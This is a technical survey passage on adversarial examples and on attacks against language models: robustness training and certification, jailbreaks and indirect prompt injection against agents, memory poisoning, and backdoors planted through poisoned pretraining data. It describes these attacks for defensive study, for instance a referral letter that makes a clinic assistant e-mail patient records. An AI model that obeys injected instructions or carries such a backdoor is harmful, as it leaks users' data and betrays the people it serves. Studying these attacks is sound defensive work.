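### Adversarial training

The most successful defence trains the model on attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as a contest between the attacker, who picks the change, and the developer, who picks the weights $w$:

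$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \ell(f_w(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

In each training step, the program runs a short attack on every image in a batch, using the model's current weights. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping their original, correct labels. Because each update changes the model, the program has to compute new attacks for every batch.

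The inner attack only approximates the maximum. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, notes that the developer is therefore minimising a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A model trained this way may resist every known attack but has no guarantee against a new one.

With the usual ten attack steps, each training step in this method takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training a whole model.

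Training with a single attack step takes less computation, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that plain one-step training produced a model with 61.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the same method gave 84.89% accuracy on clean images but 0% robust accuracy, because the network had learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. Kurakin and colleagues found a related problem in 2016, when some of their models did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute the change to each image, and the models had learned to infer the label from that change.

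Safeguards now make one-step training workable, at least for small networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), one-step training collapsed in half the runs without the safeguard and in none of four runs with it. The safeguarded models reached 50.44% robust accuracy under one strong set of attacks, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step method.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

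Adversarially trained models make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than ordinary models do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models listed on RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard, and none matched the best ordinary model for its dataset. The leading CIFAR-10 model among them classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many errors.

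Some of the gap comes from comparing different network designs. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures are rough because, for about half the comparisons, ordinary accuracy was known only for a related design.

A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. In TRADES, a widely used training loss, a higher $\beta$ puts more weight on robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found that raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 cut clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and then fell, so raising $\beta$ further improved neither clean nor robust accuracy.

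Goodfellow's point that the value of robustness depends on how often attacks occur also applies here. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on every attacked image, the leading robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attackers submit more than about 7% of the images. Adversarial training can also weaken privacy by making a model reveal more about its training records.

Researchers still don't know whether robustness must always reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks no classifier can be both robust and accurate, and other researchers have argued that a better definition of robustness removes the conflict. The gap has narrowed in practice, and the best model by Wu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 95.76% and is nearly as robust as the leaderboard's top entry.

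### The best results so far

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks when these find more errors. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the maintainers exclude defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when the model is in use, because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

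The top entries on both leaderboards are by Amini and colleagues and date from 2024. In July 2026 Bunzel found no newer models on the leaderboard, so anyone looking for the best results also has to search the literature.

| Benchmark and budget | Result | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, reported by Bunzel | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
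| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 2024 | – | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, reported by Bunzel | 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 2026 | 76.30% | 56.42% |

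The best ImageNet result is nearly nine points above the leaderboard's top entry. The two benchmarks can't be compared directly, because the ImageNet attack budget allows only half as much change to each pixel.

These numbers are also a poor guide to robustness under other budgets. The CIFAR-10 model by Huang and colleagues withstands 91.74% of attacks at 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255. It was trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, and its robust accuracy under the standard $\ell_2$ budget is 73.68%, compared with 87.28% for the leaderboard's best model under that budget.

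### How far scaling helps

Most recent progress has come from more data, larger models and longer training. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate millions more. In results collected by Huang and colleagues, a standard recipe without generated images reached 55.27% robust accuracy. A similar network reached 63.35% with one million generated images, and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training.

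Wu and colleagues saw smaller gains from larger models and more training. Their baseline reached 71.31%, a larger model 72.17%, and the smaller model with three times as much training 72.52%. The larger model with five times as much training reached 74.97%.

Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks, then finished with a short phase on full-sized images with stronger ones. The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 11.4 points above the previous best. Although it had trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes, it also beat the previous records for models trained that way under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets, by 14.2 and 12.9 points.

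Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on generated data of varying amount and quality, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from these three variables. On CIFAR-10, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Even reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their own record model took a little over $10^{21}$. The extrapolation deserves some suspicion because it spans nine orders of magnitude and covers only one family of networks, but it suggests that scale alone won't make classifiers fully robust.

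The 90% ceiling arises because people also misclassify some of the attacked images. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model, and often got them wrong too. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would have been 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed the labelled object clearly. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, so the model's "wrong" answer was arguably right. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

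Three people from the research team is a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not them. The finding still undermines one of the benchmark's basic assumptions, that a change within 8/255 never alters what the picture shows, since on images this small it sometimes does.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence proves that a classifier is robust instead of searching for attacks. Checking an ordinary network exactly is impractical at useful sizes because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Researchers instead build classifiers that are easier to reason about.

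Randomised smoothing can do this with almost any existing model. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one, and runs the model on all of them. The final answer is the class that gets the most votes. If the true share of votes for the winner is $p$, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is the point with 90% of the distribution below it, about 1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$.

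The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the classes. In that arrangement, the model answers "cat" everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and "dog" everywhere on the other, and the input lies on the cat side at distance $R$ from the boundary. The noise leaves it on that side with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$, which is $p$. If the attacker moves the input a distance $r$ straight towards the boundary, the probability falls to $\Phi((R-r)/\sigma)$, which equals one half exactly when $r = R$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019, without assuming anything about the model's internals, that no other arrangement with the same $p$ lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

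An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows a change of only about 3/255 per value. An attacker with the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget can change every value by 8/255, which has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74. Certifying a radius of 1.74 with $\sigma = 0.5$ would require the winning class to get about 99.97% of the votes. For an ImageNet picture, a change of 4/255 per value has an $\ell_2$ size of about 6.1, which is far too large to certify in practice with this amount of noise. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also lowers $p$ by destroying detail that the model needs.

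The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, that shows only that $p$ is above about 0.99993, which caps the radius at around 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The model also has to run 100,000 times for that one image. Brau and colleagues see this heavy computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the method's two main drawbacks.

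They favour networks that limit by design how quickly the scores can change. If the vector of class scores never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input, measured in $\ell_2$, then the gap between the two highest scores gives a certificate directly:

$$R = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With $L = 1$ and a gap of 0.9, the radius is again about 0.64, but computing it takes a single run of the model and involves no randomness. The difficulty is building a network with a small, known $L$ that still classifies well.

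Either kind of certificate proves only that the answer is stable, so a model that confidently misreads a scan can get a large certified radius for its mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. The certificate also covers only the distance it was computed for, so it doesn't apply to a rotated scan or another person's scan.

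### Why detection is not an easy way out

The clinic's service could reject scans that look altered and send them to a radiologist, but detecting altered scans may not be much easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector for changes up to $\varepsilon$ can be turned into an equally good classifier for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$.

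The construction starts with a detector that labels the clean image $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects the image. An attacker submits $\hat{x}$, which lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the constructed classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ away from $x$, so its label is also right.

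A similar argument works in the other direction. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long on a real image for this method to be a practical way to build a classifier, but Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are believable. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255. At the time, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

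Tramèr gives a good reason to doubt that a slow classifier could be that good, although nobody had tried to build one. He argues that the known obstacle to robustness is a shortage of data, and that nobody knows how to make up for it with slow computation. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. This argument does not prove that the claims were false.

The theorem also applies to each image separately, so it doesn't include the protection a service gains by blocking an account after several suspicious inputs.

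### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples more than a decade after their discovery. The linear explanation from 2014 accounts for how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a score, but not for why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the weakness comes partly from the data. Images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, and a model trained only for accuracy will use them. An attacker can then change these patterns without a person noticing. This would explain why attacks transfer between models, since different models trained on similar data would learn the same patterns. It would also explain why robust models are less accurate on clean images, since they have to ignore useful information.

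A newer explanation of adversarial examples is based on superposition, the term researchers use when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Networks often do this. For example, a common ImageNet classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 internal numbers. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that this interference does little harm on natural images, because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce.

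In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using toy models and one standard image classifier. They concluded that it is at least one cause, and they think it might be the main one. This explanation may be compatible with the one based on non-robust features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent in the same space. On average, the dropped features interfered with others more than the features the network kept.

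Salvatore and colleagues instead took a geometric approach, generating images that a network confidently assigns to one class and measuring how many dimensions these images spread over. Many of the images look like noise to a person. On CIFAR-10, they spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one class spread over only about 10 by the same measure. If the region that the network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. In a simple mathematical model, raising a region's dimension from very low to full cut the average squared distance to it from about 500 to about 50.

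They then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had class regions of lower dimension. This fits their explanation but doesn't show which is the cause. The measurement may also exaggerate the effect, because they counted only images that a network classified with over 90% confidence. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident even on CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so the threshold selects a much more unusual set of images for them, and that alone might explain the lower dimension.

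## Hostile instructions to language models and agents

Research on altered images depends on a perturbation budget and a correct label, which attacks on language models usually lack. An attacker may type anything, and even when there is an original text, the number of altered words is a poor measure of how much it has changed, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. There is also usually no single correct answer. A question about medicines, for example, has many acceptable and unacceptable replies, and people disagree about some of them. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge, often another language model, decides have met the attacker's goal.

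Language models also lack separate channels for data and instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Developers can put markers around untrusted text in a language model's input, but the markers are tokens too, and only training makes the model treat the marked text as data.

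### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an output that the developer trained the model to refuse. The attacker needs only the ability to send prompts, and as with other misuse, the harm usually falls on someone other than the user.

In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing instructions in something the model will read while working for that user, such as an e-mail or a shared file. The attacker needs no account on the system. Vassilev and colleagues sort the possible harms into violations of availability, integrity and privacy. An injected instruction can stop an assistant from using one of its functions, make it recommend a fraudulent product, or make it send the user's private data to the attacker.

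Suppose the clinic adds an assistant that reads referral letters, looks up patient records and sends e-mails. An employee who gets it to write a forged prescription has jailbroken it. In a prompt injection, an outsider could write a letter that makes the assistant e-mail a patient's record to a stranger when an innocent employee opens it.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection call for different defences. A developer can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, or check customers' identities before giving them access. Neither helps much against prompt injection, where the account belongs to the victim. But the victim also wants to stop the attack, so the assistant can ask them to confirm an action, such as sending a record to a particular address. Asking for confirmation would be pointless with a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker.

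Sources define "prompt injection" differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user and "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by a third party. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "prompt injection" for any attack that makes a system treat the attacker's content as instructions, and count jailbreaking as one possible goal. A published "prompt injection" rate may therefore refer to attacks by the user or by a third party.

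A model can become more resistant to prompt injection while refusing malicious users less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In coding and computer-use tests where users made malicious requests, the model refused less often than any other model compared. Those tests did not include the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

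### Why agents raise the stakes

A deceived chatbot produces bad text, which a person may or may not act on, whereas a deceived agent acts directly. The damage it can do depends on what it has access to. If the clinic's assistant could not open patient records, an attacker could not use a malicious letter to steal them, and if it could not send messages, the attacker would have no obvious way to get the records out. Removing either ability, however, would also remove a reason to buy the assistant.

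An attack on an agent's memory can outlast the conversation in which it started. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search could corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing unusual to notice at either time. One attack in the survey planted false memories through ordinary queries alone and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Attacks can also spread between agents that work together, because a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others that trust it.

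Chu reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Published attack rates therefore leave out some of the threats that come with memory.

### Scoring security and usefulness together

An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure, so a security score means little without a score for usefulness. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that measures both. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with tools that the agent can call and data that it can read or change. The 97 user tasks are ordinary errands such as booking a hotel. The 27 injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as sending the user's money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives

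$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

security cases. The benchmark reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

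The last two numbers need not add up to 100%, because an injection can confuse an agent so badly that it completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

Ordinary code scores the outcome by checking, for example, whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks against them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. A weak model can therefore have a low attack success rate without being robust.

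AgentDojo lacks helpful instructions from third parties, which matters for comparing defences. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes them, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses both benchmarks to test a model that screens an agent's actions. Such instructions are common in real work. For example, a software project may have a file that explains how to run its tests. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds in a document would resist many injections, but it would be bad at this kind of work.

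### Current attack rates

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The table also includes results for the older Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the non-browser tests.

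| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan test with strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

Only the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% measures progress, because the 33.6% figure comes from a different Gray Swan test. In September 2026, Anthropic described another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external injection benchmark.

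Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred, so an attacker who can send a hundred e-mails is much more dangerous than the single-attempt figure suggests. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

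No attack on browser agents succeeded in the 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but it does not show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes. They are not a random sample, since real attackers will look for attacks the test left out. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

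Other companies publish less. A 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that OpenAI had released a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on one type of connection to outside data, and that Google had released no injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI has since published more. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when sent directly through chat but succeeded more often through tools and outside content.

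Persistence helps jailbreakers too. According to VentureBeat, the security testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of the older GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several turns of conversation. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. This claim is harder to compare with other results because it depends on how Anthropic defines "critical".

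### Training and classifiers

The first family of defences trains the model itself to resist hostile instructions. Besides training models to refuse, some developers train them to rank the sources of their instructions, so that the system prompt takes priority over the user's message, and both take priority over a web page. This adds little overhead when the model is in use, and the defence is present wherever the model is deployed. But like other learned behaviour, it can fail on inputs unlike those in training.

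A second family of defenses adds separate classifiers that check the model's inputs, its outputs, or the tool the agent is about to use. In the original AgentDojo experiments, a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%, but the attacks were generic and did not target the detector. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects, which is likely if both are language models with similar training.

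Classifiers also block legitimate requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives. A wider margin stops more attackers but also blocks more honest security researchers. Varying the safeguards by customer can reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

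*Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) argues that a perfect jailbreak classifier is impossible without a fixed definition of acceptable behaviour, which is hard to write for a model with many uses. It also argues that a weaker model cannot consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken, which would be a problem for developers who use small, cheap models as monitors. Neither argument rules out a classifier that catches nearly all jailbreaks, and that may be enough to make attacks impractical.

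### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The third family assumes the attack on the model will succeed. Vassilev and colleagues mention designs that use several models with different permissions, or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add controls from ordinary security, including giving the agent only the privileges it needs, isolating it from the rest of the machine, and asking a person to approve certain actions.

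The clinic could split its assistant into two models. The first reads the referral letters but has no tools and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a department chosen from a list and a level of urgency. Ordinary software checks the form and rejects invalid entries. The second model can open records and send emails, but it receives only the form, not the letter. Even if a malicious letter takes over the first model completely, that model can only fill in the form incorrectly.

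In the notation used earlier for threat models, let $\mathcal{T}$ be every series of actions that the software permits after an outside text has come in, and let $D(t)$ be the damage done by a series $t$. Then, whatever the text contains,

$$\text{damage} \le \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} D(t)$$

This bound doesn't depend on the model, so the protection holds even if the model doesn't resist the attack. A more persuasive letter changes the model's output but not $\mathcal{T}$, because the software that enforces $\mathcal{T}$ doesn't act on instructions in the letter. The protection does require correct software and a sensible choice of $\mathcal{T}$. A false "urgent" on the form still gets through, which can hurt another hospital patient whose appointment is moved back.

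Useful work often requires an agent to act on outside text in ways that security rules forbid. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the account number from the file, which might come from an attacker. If the software never lets outside text decide where money goes, the agent can't pay the bill. If it makes an exception for bills, a forged bill can send money to the attacker. Another task, which asks the agent to invite a colleague to Slack using the e-mail address on her website, has the same problem.

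Asking the user to confirm the payment resolves many such cases, but it takes the user's time and relies on the user noticing that an account number is wrong. Someone who approves fifty actions a day will probably stop reading them carefully, so the designer has to limit confirmation requests to actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

These designs do much less against jailbreaks, where the harmful thing is often the text itself and the person who receives it is the attacker. The closest equivalent is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Developers can filter that knowledge out of the training data or try to remove it after training. However, Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering can make a model worse at recognising harmful content, and that attackers have recovered supposedly removed knowledge.

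### Can training remove a behaviour completely?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), cited by Vassilev and colleagues, finds that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer would then leave the model open to attack, which is a theoretical reason to doubt that training alone will ever be enough. The result needs more assumptions than this short version suggests.

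They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt, and safety training makes it very small. Once there is a prompt $s$, the odds that the model continues like the bad source follow from Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

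A prompt that is much more typical of the bad source than of the good one raises these odds. Suppose that the logarithm of the ratio grows by at least $\beta$ per sentence on average. After $n$ such sentences the odds are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$, and they reach one to one at about

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The full theorem adds a small term that depends on how closely the model has to match the bad source.

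Because of the logarithm, making the behaviour rarer gives the defender little protection. With $\alpha$ at one in a billion and $\beta = 5$, an attack needs about four sentences, and making the behaviour another thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Generating many replies and keeping the best-behaved one has a similarly small effect. A protective system prompt lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

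Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with mild behaviours such as disagreeableness. Their fitted values predicted that the model would switch after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. They also found signs that safety training raises $\beta$ and lowers $\alpha$, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. They leave this as a conjecture.

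The weak point is the assumption about $\beta$, which requires the bad source to stay bad, and clearly different from the good one, however long the prompt gets. A developer who trains a model on long hostile conversations is trying to break this assumption. Nobody can separate a real model into its two sources to check whether the assumption still holds, so Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins. Without the assumption, a tiny probability of bad behaviour proves very little, since a language model gives almost any sentence some probability.

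*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming instead that the attacker can move the model's output distribution up to a distance $\epsilon$ towards the harmful region. This brings back a kind of perturbation budget, but it measures the change in the output, so nobody can tell whether a prompt is within the budget just by reading it.

Even if both results apply to current models, they concern what a model will write when it receives the right prompt. They don't show that an attacker will find that prompt easily, or before the provider closes the account. Vassilev and colleagues argue that models should still be tested before release, because blocking the known attacks can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. In the clinic example, the form would still have the same few fields even if some letter were proven to make the first model write anything.

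## Corrupted training data and corrupted weights

Poisoning attackers corrupt a model before anyone uses it. The hospital that sells training scans to the clinic can cause the model to misread a later scan without altering that scan. Other attackers change the weights directly, including malicious clients in federated learning and publishers of ready-made models.

### Kinds of poisoning

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, as in the attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. Such poisoning is usually easy to notice because it lowers ordinary accuracy figures. The simplest version mislabels training examples, but according to NIST's taxonomy, this may require mislabeling a large share of the data.

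Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few inputs the attacker has picked in advance, such as one patient's scans, and leaves its other outputs unchanged. This is easy for a data supplier that also controls the labels, so most research on it concerns the clean-label case, in which someone else labels the data. The other kinds of data poisoning have clean-label versions too. NIST describes a real case from VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family.

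A backdoor changes a model's answer on any input that contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first one in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing those images' labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

In federated learning, a malicious client can plant a backdoor by sending an update large enough to outweigh the others. To ruin the shared model's accuracy, an attacker usually needs to control a large share of the clients. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the malicious clients no longer take part regularly. The server can limit the size of updates or discard unusual ones, but attackers who know the rule can shape their updates to pass it.

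The real-world poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy all involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down within a day. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of e-mails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test set consists of ordinary inputs, and ordinary inputs don't contain the trigger. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that do. If a backdoored model $f'$ agrees with the clean model $f$ everywhere else, then

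$$|\mathrm{accuracy}(f') - \mathrm{accuracy}(f)| \le \Pr[x \in T]$$

For a nonsense phrase, the probability on the right is practically zero, and no test set of a realistic size would reveal the difference.

Real training on poisoned data could still disturb the model's other answers. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates this effect exactly for a single artificial neuron and idealised data. If the attacker poisons a small share $\pi$ of one class, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. Poisoning 1% of the class therefore changes accuracy by on the order of 0.01 percentage points.

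A backdoor trigger must be stronger when less of the training data is poisoned. In a linear model, the calculated strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ as the poisoned share $\pi$ shrinks, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a model that learns its own features, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong. Experiments with small image classifiers showed the same gap between the two kinds of training.

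A backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears in an input, so the hospital needed an accomplice at a clinic. Supplying the trigger is easier with a language-model agent, because anyone whose text the agent reads can do it.

Sometimes the attacker can wait for the trigger to occur on its own. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the victim's own requests contain the trigger, a file path with a certain company's name in it. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the calendar year.

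### 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 22 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to place 22 billion poisoned tokens, which hardly anyone could do. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether attackers need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

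They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which makes eight set-ups. Each set-up received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds:

$$8 \times 3 \times 3 = 72 \text{ models}$$

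Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. An attack counted as successful if it raised the output's perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no better protected than the smallest, even though it saw more than 20 times as much clean data.

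In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German. Although the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

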